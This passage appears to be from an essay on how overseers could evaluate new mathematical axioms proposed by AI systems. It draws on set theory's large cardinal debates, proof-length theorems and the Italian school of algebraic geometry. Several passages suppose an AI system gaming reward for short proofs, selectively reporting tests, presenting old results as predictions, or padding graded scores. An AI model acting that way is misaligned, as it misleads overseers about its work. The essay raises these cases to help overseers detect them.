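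That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but less serious for an overseer with a definite purpose, who can choose weights to suit it. For example, an overseer who wants an axiom for proving that software is safe can give most of the weight to consistency and checkable consequences, and almost none to elegance. The overseer should write the weights down before seeing the proposals, because afterwards it is easy to choose weights that favour an axiom one already likes.

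### Whether the two kinds are separate

Barton and colleagues doubt that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons can guide anyone's choice of axioms. Intrinsic reasons appeal to what follows from the concept of set, but set theorists have worked with at least four such concepts. On the iterative conception, sets form in stages, each stage containing the sets whose members appeared earlier. On another conception, sets are the collections that are not too big. The powerset axiom, which says that all the subsets of a set together form a set, looks natural on the first conception and doubtful on the second. The reverse is true of the axiom of replacement. When two people disagree about what their concepts imply, they have no agreed method for persuading each other.

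Extrinsic reasons have the opposite fault, because nearly every new axiom succeeds at something. Barton and colleagues also question whether mathematicians can recognise depth. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked research mathematicians to rate an unattributed proof from a collection of supposedly beautiful ones. Some rated it high and others low on each of four dimensions, including beauty and usefulness, and neither their field nor their seniority predicted the ratings. The study concerned one proof rather than an axiom, so it is only indirect evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that experts can reliably judge whether a new framework is deep.

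The two kinds of reason can also be hard to separate. Zermelo treated the success of the axiom of choice as a sign that it was self-evident. Barton and colleagues suggest treating all reasons for axioms as attempts to find the best explanation of the mathematics that people already accept. A good explanation should be consistent, agree with well-established results and predict new ones. Heron objects that nobody has said what it means for an axiom to explain a theorem, and that these virtues are enough without the idea of explanation. He seems to be right about choosing an axiom, so an overseer could apply the three tests without deciding what an explanation is.

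### An overseer who lacks the concept

The distinction is still useful to an overseer, who needs to know which reasons they can check without the new concept. They can't check intrinsic reasons this way, or many extrinsic ones. Suppose an AI system reports that its axiom unifies three theories, all about objects that only the system understands. A proof assistant can confirm the derivations, but the overseer can't tell whether unifying those theories is an achievement. The extrinsic reasons an overseer can use are consequences that the system can state in familiar terms, along with shorter proofs of theorems that people already wanted.

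The lost intrinsic reasons might not have settled much. Hadamard and Lebesgue both knew what a set was but reached opposite conclusions about the axiom of choice. Frege understood his own system as well as anyone could, but its Basic Law V still led to a contradiction. On this evidence, a framework that people find natural does not deserve much more trust than one they find strange.

An intrinsic reason is more valuable where a claim cannot be checked. Experiments can test part of Proposal C, but good laboratory results support its claim about circumstances that nobody can stage only if the same pattern continues there. An engineer who understood why the property prevents a network from turning against its operators could judge whether that reason still applied, which would be impossible from the laboratory results alone. Friedman and Ternullo (2015), in *The Search for New Axioms in the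 Hyperuniverse Programme*, likewise doubt that purely extrinsic grounds would be enough for accepting a new axiom of set theory.

They also argue that an axiom can follow from a concept without being self-evident, because people may uncover what a concept involves only gradually. This weakens the premise that intrinsic reasons are out of reach, since overseers might learn an AI system's concept and assess the intrinsic reasons later. Similarly, Zermelo published his axioms in 1908, but the iterative conception began to take shape only around 1930, and Barton and colleagues date the first full accounts of it to 1967 and 1971. Textbooks now often present the conception first, as if the axioms had come from it.

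That history also shows why a newly learned concept is weak support for the axioms that came with it. Students who learn what a set is from the standard axioms will find those axioms obvious. People taught by an AI system might find its axiom obvious for the same reason. Zermelo's evidence was better in this respect, because mathematicians had relied on choice before anyone stated it or taught it to them.

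An overseer could try to recreate that advantage by having people learn the concept from examples and problems that leave out the axiom. The overseer would then show them the axiom and its strongest rival without saying which one the system prefers. If they reliably chose the system's axiom, that would be some evidence that it belongs to the concept. Someone other than the system would have to supply the examples, because the system could select ones that make its axiom look natural. If only the system has the concept, there may be nobody else who can supply them.

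## How set theorists judged large cardinal axioms by their consequences

Set theorists accept several large cardinal axioms mainly for extrinsic reasons, so their history shows how much such reasons can justify. After some sixty years of work, there is a strong case for using these axioms to answer questions about definable sets of real numbers. But they do not help settle the continuum hypothesis, though Gödel had hoped new axioms of this kind might.

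### What the axioms assert

According to *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026), a large cardinal axiom asserts that there is an uncountable infinity with properties like those of ℵ₀, the size of the set of natural numbers. For example, nobody can reach ℵ₀ by collecting all the subsets of a finite set or by combining finitely many finite sets, because the result is always finite. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable infinity that is out of reach in the same way. The sets that mathematicians can build below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so its existence implies that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC therefore cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent.

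Measurable cardinals, which Stanisław Ulam defined in 1930, are much larger. If κ is measurable, one can label every subset of a set of size κ "large" or "small" so that single points are small, a subset is large exactly when its complement is small, and any collection of fewer than κ large subsets has a large overlap. The subsets of the natural numbers can also be labelled this way, with the overlap condition holding for finite collections. Woodin cardinals are stronger still, and their definition is more technical.

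Intrinsic reasons support only the weakest of these axioms. Some set theorists argue from reflection principles, which say roughly that anything true of the whole universe of sets is also true of some set in it. These principles yield inaccessible cardinals and somewhat more. But Koellner (2003) proved in *The Search for New Axioms* that no reflection principle known to be consistent can settle a significant share of what ZFC leaves open. Anyone who wants to justify Woodin cardinals has to argue from their consequences, the most important of which concern infinite games.

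### Infinite games

Suppose two players take turns choosing the digits of an endless decimal. Before they start, they agree on a set A of numbers. Player I wins if the resulting number is in A, and Player II wins otherwise.

Let A be the set of fractions. A number is a fraction exactly when its digits eventually repeat, so Player II can win by ignoring the opponent and playing 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on, with one more 0 each time. If the whole decimal eventually repeated, Player II's digits would too, but they never do. A rule that wins whatever the opponent plays is a winning strategy. Set theorists call a game determined if either player has a winning strategy. They usually let the players choose any natural numbers instead of digits, as Neeman does in *Determinacy and Large Cardinals* (2006).

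Every game that must end after a fixed number of moves, with a win for one side, is determined. If Player I cannot force a win, Player II can always reply in a way that leaves Player I still unable to force one, so Player II has won when the moves run out. This argument fails for an infinite game, which has no last move. Using the axiom of choice, one can construct a set A for which neither player has a winning strategy. The claim that all such games are determined therefore contradicts choice, as the online article *Axiom of determinacy* points out. Set theorists who want to keep choice assume determinacy only for definable sets. Projective determinacy says that the game is determined whenever A is projective.

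### Determinacy and the projective sets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) traces the questions that determinacy answers back to 1883, when Cantor and Ivar Bendixson proved that every closed set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers, so no closed set is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis. French and Russian analysts extended such results to the Borel sets, which are built from closed sets by repeatedly combining countably many of them and taking complements. They then tried the projective sets, whose construction also uses projection, which means taking the shadow that a set in the plane casts on a line. Progress stopped after 1937 because ZFC cannot answer the remaining questions, as the methods of Gödel and Cohen later showed.

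Another game shows how determinacy answers one of them. Player I plays any finite string of 0s and 1s, Player II adds a single 0 or 1, and they repeat this forever. Player I wins if the resulting sequence is in A. If Player I has a winning strategy, different series of choices by Player II produce different members of A, so A is as large as the set of real numbers. If Player II has a winning strategy, a short argument matches each member of A with a position in the game at which it can no longer be reached. Each position is matched with at most one member of A, and there are only countably many positions, so A is countable. Projective determinacy therefore implies that every uncountable projective set is as large as the set of real numbers. Similar games show that every projective set has a well-defined length.

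Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus introduced determinacy in 1962 without reference to large cardinals. In the late 1960s Robert Solovay conjectured that large cardinals imply determinacy for definable sets, and from 1984 onward Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin proved this. Infinitely many Woodin cardinals are enough for projective determinacy. The three also proved a kind of converse, which Steel explains in *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (Feferman, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), a published panel discussion. Projective determinacy is true exactly when, for every n, the axiom that there are n Woodin cardinals proves no false statement about real numbers at a matching level of complexity.

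Projective determinacy also follows from other axioms. One is the proper forcing axiom, which doesn't mention games and says roughly that the universe of sets already contains many of the objects that Cohen's method could add to it. Steel reported that every natural theory known to be at least as strong as projective determinacy implies it, and so gives the same answers about projective sets. He saw no hint of a reasonable competitor. If those answers merely reflected the wishes of people who like large cardinals, we would expect axioms that other people introduced for other purposes to disagree with them at least sometimes.

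However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this orderly pattern holds only among theories that "arise in nature". Logicians can construct artificial pairs of theories in which neither can interpret the other. The pattern describes theories that human mathematicians have thought of, and those mathematicians share a training and a small stock of methods.

### Theorems that no longer need the axiom

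In several cases mathematicians first proved a theorem from a large cardinal axiom and later found a proof without it. Steel gave three examples in 2000, and the work of Richard Laver and Patrick Dehornoy is a fourth. There are probably others, but set theorists usually cite these four, which are not equally impressive.

Martin proved in 1970 that a measurable cardinal implies Borel determinacy, the claim that the game is determined whenever A is a Borel set. Mathematicians could then prove it in ZFC only for the simplest Borel sets. Harvey Friedman then showed that any proof must apply the power set operation uncountably many times, far more often than ordinary mathematics requires. In 1975 Martin found a proof in ZFC that does this. The result was not a complete surprise, since mathematicians had already proved the simpler cases one after another.

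Martin had once been sure he could refute the axiom of determinacy. He doubted its consequence for Turing degrees, which sort infinite sequences by how much a computer could calculate with access to them. Determinacy implies that any property of these degrees either holds for all degrees above some point or fails for all degrees above some point. Martin knew many odd properties of degrees, but none he checked was a counterexample. This is the most convincing of the four cases because an expert who knew where to look was trying to refute the axiom.

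Steel's other example, Borel Wadge determinacy, is weaker evidence. This statement about comparing Borel sets follows immediately from Borel determinacy. Alain Louveau and Jean Saint Raymond proved it from much weaker assumptions, but the statement was already a theorem of ZFC, so their proof did not confirm anything new about large cardinals.

The fourth case involves one of the strongest axioms that set theorists still think consistent. I3 asserts that a truth-preserving map like the one in Reinhardt's axiom exists from a certain initial part of the universe of sets to itself. It is only a little weaker than an axiom that Kunen refuted. One can apply such a map to another such map, and because the maps preserve truths, this operation obeys the left distributive law:

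x ∗ (y ∗ z) = (x ∗ y) ∗ (x ∗ z).

Averaging two numbers obeys the law too. The word problem is to find a method of deciding whether the law makes two given expressions equal when both use only the letter x. For example, x ∗ (x ∗ x) equals (x ∗ x) ∗ (x ∗ x). A computer can search for a way of rewriting one expression as the other, but if there isn't one, the search may never end. For any two expressions, either they are equal or one of them, after rewriting, is an opening part of the other. Laver used I3 to prove that both cannot be true of the same pair, so a computer can search for both and stop when it finds either.

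The question is about finite strings of symbols, so it was strange to need an enormous infinity to answer it. Dehornoy soon used braids to prove the same fact without I3, and discovered a new way of ordering braids in the process. If the fact had been false, a finite calculation would have shown it, and I3 would have been inconsistent. That was a real risk, because I3 is so close to an axiom that Kunen had refuted.

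Like Gödel's example from number theory, these cases are good evidence that large cardinal axioms are consistent but much weaker evidence that they are true. The cases also show that these axioms can guide people to theorems, which a consistent axiom need not do.

One of Laver's predictions is still open. His tables give, for each n, an operation on the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ. The operation obeys the left distributive law, and a ∗ 1 is a + 1, except that the last number goes back to 1. The table for n = 2 is:

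| ∗ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first row repeats after two entries. In larger tables the repeating block is longer, reaching sixteen entries by n = 9. According to *Laver's results and low-dimensional topology* (2014), mathematicians can construct the tables and prove their basic properties without any large cardinal. I3 implies that the repeating block grows without limit, so some table has a block of 32. But the first such table, if it exists, is what *Laver tables and combinatorics* (2018) calls "incredibly large", and no computer could construct it. Qi (2025) proved in *Notes on Laver Tables* that the table size needed for longer blocks eventually outgrows every computable function that Peano arithmetic can prove is defined for every input. *Non-dyadic Laver algebras* reported in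 October 2026 that every known proof of unlimited growth still uses I3.

A ZFC proof that the block never gets beyond sixteen would refute I3, and a ZFC proof that it grows without limit would be another success for I3. Until someone finds either proof, an overseer should treat the growth as unconfirmed, because it is a claim that certain numbers exist, and a consistent theory can prove such a claim even when it is false.

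### Whether mathematics needs new axioms

Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, was the main sceptic on the 2000 panel. He thought nearly all mathematics outside logic could be done in systems much weaker than ZFC, and he saw "not a shred of evidence" that problems such as those on the Millennium Prize list would need anything stronger. Steel agreed that ZFC would probably settle the Riemann hypothesis, but he said this would remain an educated guess until someone did it. The 2026 proof, which needed no new axioms, supports Feferman's view. Lean's logic is a little stronger than ZFC, roughly ZFC plus some inaccessible cardinals, but the proof probably does not need the extra strength.

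Friedman had found some candidates for simple statements about finite objects that nobody could prove without large cardinals. Feferman replied that these statements did not show a need for the axioms themselves. The statements are equivalent, or nearly so, to the claim that the axioms are 1-consistent, which is slightly stronger than saying they are consistent. One could accept that claim and still doubt that any large cardinal exists. Steel called this a dodge and compared it to the theory "There are no electrons, but mid-size objects behave as if there were." He thought that no mathematician would work differently after adopting this position.

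Steel may be right about mathematicians, but an overseer has reason to treat the two claims separately. Someone who wants only results about numbers can ask for evidence of 1-consistency, which the successful predictions help to provide, without deciding whether Woodin cardinals exist.

Feferman also asked why anyone should expect the good behaviour of Borel sets to extend to all projective sets, since it does not extend to all sets. Supporters of determinacy answer that badly behaved sets come from the axiom of choice, which provides sets that nobody can define, and that sets with definitions should behave well. This expectation is reasonable, but it is the point in dispute, since some consistent axioms imply that it is false.

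Penelope Maddy, also on the panel, proposed judging an axiom by whether it helps a particular group of mathematicians reach their goals, rather than by whether mathematics needs it. Mathematicians did not need non-Euclidean geometry when they invented it. She argued that Woodin cardinals pass her test because they give set theorists the complete theory of projective sets that they had wanted for decades. In a mailing-list exchange shortly before the panel, Friedman accepted this for set theorists but not for mathematicians in general (*Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?*, 2000). He wrote that other set theorists with different goals might reasonably adopt a rival axiom, and that most mathematicians would be better served by the rival or by no new axiom. He expected his own results about finite objects to change most mathematicians' minds eventually. *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism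 on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025) still describes ZFC as the standard foundation of mainstream mathematics.

### The case for a smaller universe

The rival Friedman had in mind is V = L. L is the smaller universe in which Gödel had shown that the continuum hypothesis holds. It contains only sets that one can build up in stages by explicit definitions. V = L is the axiom that these are all the sets there are. It implies the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, and it rules out measurable cardinals.

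Quine favoured V = L because it is simple and economical, and he thought people should not assume more objects than science requires. He said that the axiom "inactivates the more gratuitous flights of higher set theory", a remark Decock quotes in *A Lakatosian Approach to the Quine-Maddy Debate* (2002). Decock points out that Quine took up V = L only late in life, in a few brief passages, and had lost touch with current set theory by then. But Decock also thinks it is too early to declare Quine or Maddy the winner, since they belong to different research traditions with different standards.

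Maddy's rule, "maximise", is that set theory should leave room for as many mathematical structures as possible. Steel sharpened the rule, and Maddy endorsed that version in a post titled *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (2000). A mathematician who accepts measurable cardinals can understand everything a believer in V = L says by taking it as a description of L. The believer in V = L has no equally faithful way to understand talk of measurable cardinals. So accepting large cardinals gives up nothing, while accepting V = L only limits the questions people can ask.

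Under V = L, there is also a projective set with no well-defined length, so the orderly theory breaks down almost at once. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants that theory, but Quine did not. He also wanted a smaller universe, so the rule to maximise would not persuade him. Most set theorists appear to reject V = L, but their agreement reflects their goals as well as their evidence.

### The continuum hypothesis and the multiverse

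Large cardinals cannot settle the continuum hypothesis because Cohen's method can make it true or false by adding comparatively few sets to a universe. Azriel Levy and Solovay showed that such a small addition leaves a measurable cardinal measurable, and the same holds for the other standard large cardinals. Any universe containing such a cardinal therefore has an extension where the hypothesis is true and another where it is false, both with the cardinal intact. By contrast, Woodin proved that if there are enough Woodin cardinals, no extension of this kind can change the answer to any question about projective sets.

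Feferman thought the continuum hypothesis had no answer because the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is "inherently vague". Steel thought that more work might make the idea precise. But he allowed that several incompatible axioms might one day complete the theory equally well, and that choosing among them might then be like choosing among languages that people can translate into each other. Carnap held a similar view of frameworks in general.

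Joel David Hamkins, a mathematician and philosopher, holds a multiverse view, on which there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and none is the real one. He thinks the question of the continuum hypothesis is answered by what mathematicians already know about how it behaves across these universes. He also argues that no new axiom could settle the hypothesis in the way Gödel hoped, because set theorists have so much experience of universes where it holds and universes where it fails that they would see any axiom excluding one kind as a needless restriction, however natural it looked at first.

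The argument from experience is a prediction about what people will accept, and with a different history they might have accepted different things. Hamkins himself makes this point in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2026), a talk at the University of Notre Dame. He imagines that the inventors of calculus had given an exact account of infinitesimals from the start. Their successors would have wanted axioms that describe a single number system containing infinitesimals. The continuum hypothesis implies that there is essentially only one such system of the standard kind, but without it there may be many. Mathematicians might then have adopted the hypothesis as an axiom for much the same reasons they adopted the axiom of choice. If Hamkins is right, an axiom's success depends partly on which problems people happened to work on first.

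### The debate in 2026

Recent work has made the top of the hierarchy look less orderly. Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke have proposed exacting cardinals. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) places their strength between I3 and the next standard axiom above it. The existence of exacting cardinals implies that some sets have no definition of a certain very general type, a result that does not follow from the usual large cardinal axioms. Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) presents exacting cardinals and a stronger version as a challenge to a long-standing plan for describing the whole universe of sets.

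According to *On cover exacting cardinals* (2026), supporters of exacting cardinals argue that anyone who accepts them must also accept that either a well-known conjecture of Woodin's is false or some large cardinal axioms contradict each other. Gabriel Goldberg argues that most of the reasons for exacting cardinals apply equally to a stronger notion, cover exacting cardinals. Yet no cardinal above an extendible cardinal, a well-established type, can be cover exacting. So set theorists cannot assume that there are arbitrarily large cardinals of both types, even though they have similar reasons for each. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) reasonably distinguishes the small large cardinals, which it considers well justified, from the very large ones, for which it considers the evidence promising but not yet conclusive.

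Set theorists do not seem to have had to judge an axiom proposed by an AI system yet, but AI systems have proved theorems in set theory and helped people to prove them. *𝔡 = ω₁ implies 𝔞 = ω₁* (2026) proves a theorem relating two infinite numbers. Its author worked on the argument for several weeks with Claude and GPT models. The two main ideas were the author's own, but the author says that the paper would not exist without the models. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists nine groups of results in logic and computability from the papers that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and all of these results are theorems.

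One of these concerns the Partition Principle, which says that a set divided into separate parts never has more parts than members. The axiom of choice implies this, since one can choose a member from each part. For over a century nobody knew whether the principle implies the axiom of choice, until OpenAI's model proved that it does not. Karagila, a specialist who had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution, looked at the paper and could not work out its strategy. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026), he complains of muddled writing and strange lemmas and refuses to spend time on it. Lean can check a theorem without him, but the case for large cardinals took decades of voluntary work by specialists like him, and a new axiom would need the same kind of attention.

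### Proposal A

Even strong evidence from projective sets would not support Proposal A's answer to the continuum hypothesis. The large cardinal axioms have as good a record on projective sets as any axiom is likely to get, and they are compatible with both the hypothesis and its negation. The overseer should therefore judge A's claims separately, and might accept what A implies about projective sets while leaving its answer to the continuum hypothesis undecided.

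A useful early step would be to find out whether A implies or contradicts projective determinacy. If A were at least as strong as projective determinacy but contradicted it, it would break a pattern that held for every natural theory Steel knew of. That would be a good reason to look for a contradiction in A, but it wouldn't prove that there is one, because nobody knows whether the pattern extends to axioms that AI systems invent.

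The overseer could also look for other axioms that lead to the same answers as A. The proper forcing axiom was persuasive because people had introduced it for another purpose. If the system that proposed A supplied ten more axioms that all imply A's answer to the continuum hypothesis, they would add very little support for A, since the system could have designed them to agree. A separate group would provide stronger support if it arrived at an axiom with the same consequences while working on other problems and unaware of A.

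Martin's test would be easier to repeat now than in the 1960s. Specialists could pick consequences of A that they expect to be false, and AI provers could try to refute them in ZFC. The specialists should choose questions that were open before A appeared, because the system could otherwise present theorems it had already proved in ZFC as predictions. If the provers found no refutation, the overseer would have better reason to think A consistent.

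## Measuring fruitfulness and when it misleads

Set theorists judged large cardinal axioms by their success over several decades, without an agreed way of scoring it. An overseer with less time would need an agreed method. Fruitfulness is a framework's power to solve problems, shorten proofs, unify results and open new questions. The overseer could separately score new checkable consequences, shorter proofs, breadth (the range of problems the framework helps with) and new questions. Some of these are easy to count, but a framework can do well on all of them and still lead people to false conclusions.

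### Information per step of search

If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot exactly cover the 62 squares that remain. Someone who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure, but counting the squares of each colour proves that no arrangement works. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one square of each colour.

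Asvin G. uses this puzzle to explain that a good concept increases the information a solver gains per unit of search. Counting colours takes one step and settles a question that trying an enormous number of placements would leave open. Asvin G. uses "information" to mean the change in someone's confidence in a conjecture, so a special case that raises confidence from 50% to 95% is very informative. This differs from Claude Shannon's theory, in which a calculation cannot add information to the data it starts from, because the data already fix the answer.

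Asvin G. lists several properties that contribute, most of which match a part of fruitfulness. A concept has breadth if it helps with a family of problems, as Euler's count of bridges does for every city. A good concept also opens questions that nobody could ask before. Once mathematicians had the idea of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, they could ask what happens when someone draws a connected graph on a sphere without crossings. The number of points minus lines plus regions is always 2 (for a cube, 8 − 12 + 6). On a doughnut-shaped surface the corresponding answer is 0, so the count gave mathematicians a way to tell surfaces apart.

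Asvin G. illustrates checkable consequences with the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight, with similar elements in the same column, and this left gaps. He predicted the weight, density and chemical behaviour of an element that belonged in one of them. Chemists discovered that element, gallium, in 1875, and it matched his predictions closely.

Asvin G. also values concepts that split a hard problem into parts people can check separately. Before the germ theory of disease, a doctor whose treatment failed could not tell why. Afterwards, doctors could check whether a particular bacterium was present and whether the drug killed it in a dish. Overseers should give extra weight to concepts that split problems this way, because they make errors easier to find.

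The account's weakness is that a bad concept can change people's confidence as much as a good one. Suppose someone concludes from the chessboard that dominoes can cover any board with equal numbers of squares of each colour. This rule would settle thousands of puzzles in one step each. Ralph Gomory proved that it is correct whenever exactly two squares are missing, so a long series of tests could confirm it. But it is false in general. Removing both neighbours of a corner, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere, keeps the colours balanced but leaves no way for a domino to cover the corner.

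### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Shorter proofs seem easy to score because a computer can count the steps. In 1936 Gödel announced a theorem about how much a stronger theory can shorten proofs. Peano arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic also deals with sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic with sets of those sets, and so on. For any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some statement has a proof of some length n in one of these theories, while its shortest proof in the theory just below takes more than f(n) steps.

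Gödel never published a proof of his claim. In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss (2021) explains that others proved versions that count symbols or restrict the language. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim. He also proved a stronger result, that there is a list of statements that the higher theory can prove in at most some fixed number of steps each, while no fixed number of steps is enough to prove all of them in the lower theory.

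A self-referential sentence shows how such a gap can arise. Let S be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of S with fewer than a googolplex symbols," where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic could confirm its existence by calculation, which would refute S and make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, S is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove S by checking every string with fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of S, but any proof it has will contain at least a googolplex symbols. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent turns the short argument above into a proof of S.

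Harvey Friedman found examples that are not about proofs. One concerns trees, diagrams that branch from a single root. In any long enough list of trees where the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12 and so on, some tree fits inside a later one. Second-order arithmetic has a short proof of this. Peano arithmetic can prove it too, but the proof needs more symbols than a tower of a thousand 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on). A sceptic who accepts only Peano arithmetic could therefore check the result in principle but never in practice. For the same reason, an overseer will often have no independent way to confirm the largest reductions in proof length that a new framework offers.

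Even a false axiom can shorten proofs enormously. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) proved the general result behind the example of the continuum hypothesis and its negation in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*. To see how this works, let F be the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which is false if Peano arithmetic is consistent. For any statement P, "F or P" follows from F in one step. Without F as an axiom, proving "F or P" takes about as much work as deriving P from the assumption that F is false, and that derivation can be arbitrarily long.

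Nobody wants a proof of "F or P", but an AI system rewarded for shortening proofs could produce any number of such proofs. The overseer of Proposal A should therefore choose the theorems to compare before seeing the axiom, and choose them from those people already use. The comparison should also include any supporting results the short proofs rely on. Frege warned in 1893 that it is "easy to make a proof look short on paper" by leaving out steps. Lean prevents a system from leaving out steps, but the system can still move most of a proof into a lemma and present the last line as a great simplification.

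### Ten successful predictions

New checkable consequences are the best evidence of the four, and a simple calculation shows how strong they can be. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that a framework is sound, meaning that what it implies is true. People then verify ten of its consequences without relying on it. If the framework is sound, each consequence was certain to pass. If it is unsound, each had a 50% chance, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the framework is sound is now

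0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.91.

The odds start at 1 to 99, and every success doubles them. After five successes the chance is 24%, and after ten it is 91%. A single failure would reduce it to zero.

The assumption that a sound framework always passes is reasonable if a proof assistant has checked that the consequences really follow. The other assumptions usually fail, and each of them matters a great deal:

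| Change to the assumptions | Chance of soundness after ten successes |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| An unsound framework passes each test 90% of the time | 3% |
| All ten consequences depend on one lemma, so they pass or fail together | 2% |
| The proposer tested twenty consequences and reported only ten that passed | 2% |

An unsound framework may pass far more than half its tests, because its proposer designed it to fit what people already know. If it would pass 90% of them, an overseer needs 66 successes to reach the level of confidence that ten would give at 50%. In set theory, even a false axiom passes if it is consistent with ZFC, so the calculation can only raise an overseer's confidence that the axiom is consistent.

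Consequences of a single framework are rarely independent, since they tend to rely on the same few central results. Ten theorems from ten different parts of the framework are therefore better evidence than a hundred from one part. The overseer can use Lean to check which results each theorem depends on.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, warns that a reported result may be one the system picked from many attempts. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Also, only 38% came with any account of how anyone had checked that the results were new, although the survey's coders agreed less on this point. Novelty matters because a "prediction" that a system found in an old paper was never at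 risk of failing.

An overseer can prevent some of this by having outsiders choose which consequences to test and publish the list before testing begins. A proposer could still search through many frameworks and submit only the most successful, and the overseer would need to correct for that separately.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

The Italian school of algebraic geometry had a long record of successes and still went wrong. From about 1885 to 1935, a group centred on Rome studied algebraic surfaces, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1. Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques sorted these surfaces into a few broad classes. Mathematicians later rebuilt the classification with modern methods and found it essentially correct.

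Castelnuovo compared their method to experimental science in a passage that *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes. The two men imagined many example surfaces and guessed what properties the surfaces shared. They then tested each guess on new examples and looked for a proof only if it held. This is close to the calculation above and has the same weakness, because they used only examples they knew how to construct.

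From about 1930, under Francesco Severi, the school's standards fell and some of its results were false. In 1946 Severi published a mistaken proof that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth later constructed one with 65 nodes. Severi had also claimed in 1934 that a space that classifies sets of points on a surface always has finite dimension. David Mumford showed in 1968 that its dimension is infinite for many surfaces.

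The trouble was visible well before these refutations. One of the school's central theorems concerns the number of independent ways a curve can move within a surface. *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (Mumford, 2011) describes Enriques's 1904 proof, which everyone accepted at first. The proof counted the curves "infinitely near" to a given one. Critics then objected that an infinitely small movement may not be the start of a real one. For example, the parabola y = x² meets the line y = 0 at a single point. But if one ignores dx², as Leibniz did, a step of dx along the line from that point also seems to stay on the parabola.

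The theorem was true, and Henri Poincaré proved it by a different method in 1910. Enriques kept trying to prove it geometrically. In 1936 he published a new argument that he called "fully rigorous", although he had no clear definition of the infinitely near curves it relied on. After Enriques died, Castelnuovo edited his last book and warned readers that the argument had "many gaps". Mumford thinks Enriques had the right ideas, with about as much rigour as Leibniz's calculus, and that Alexander Grothendieck later supplied the missing definitions.

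Enriques also relied on what he could "see". On a walk, his collaborator Fabio Conforto once told him that he could not see why a certain statement was true, which both had tried and failed to prove. Enriques pointed his stick at a dog on a window sill and said it was as if Conforto were telling him he couldn't see the dog. The statement went into their book without a proof. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that the school's lack of rigour left its members unable to communicate their reasons to others. Severi later argued bitterly with critics and would not accept that his arguments were inadequate.

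An observer at the time could have noticed an undefined central idea, conclusions that only an insider could see, and objections that led to quarrels instead of repairs. But these signs would have cast as much doubt on Enriques, who was mostly right, as on Severi. They can identify results that need checking but can't establish that a result is false. They are also easier to spot now that the errors are known.

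Castelnuovo's own practice was better. He sometimes used a principle he couldn't prove, about when the number of solutions to a geometric problem stays the same as the figures move. He told his readers that his use of it rested "more on intuition" than on real mathematical reasoning, so they knew which results were at risk, and other mathematicians later supplied proofs. The school's good reputation came partly from this early care, so it was poor evidence for results that Severi obtained by looser standards. For the same reason, an overseer should start a new record for an AI system whose methods have changed.

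An AI system that supplies Lean proofs cannot repeat Severi's mistakes in the theorems, but it could still make them in arguments written in ordinary language, as much of Proposal C would be. In June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI-written proofs often treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes supporting a key claim only with an appeal to "standard arguments". Newer systems may do this less, but the overseer of C should still read the hardest step first.

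### Machine judgements of interest

A list of consequences or new questions is worth little if nobody cares about them, and AI developers increasingly ask language models to judge whether people would. In *COMPOSE* (2026), for instance, a model scores predicted theorems from 1 to 5 on mathematical content, depth, novelty, precision and specificity. A system could raise its specificity score by mentioning named theorems and explicit constants, whether or not they made the theorem more fruitful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Gangloff quotes Terence Tao's warning that AI tools in mathematics are particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

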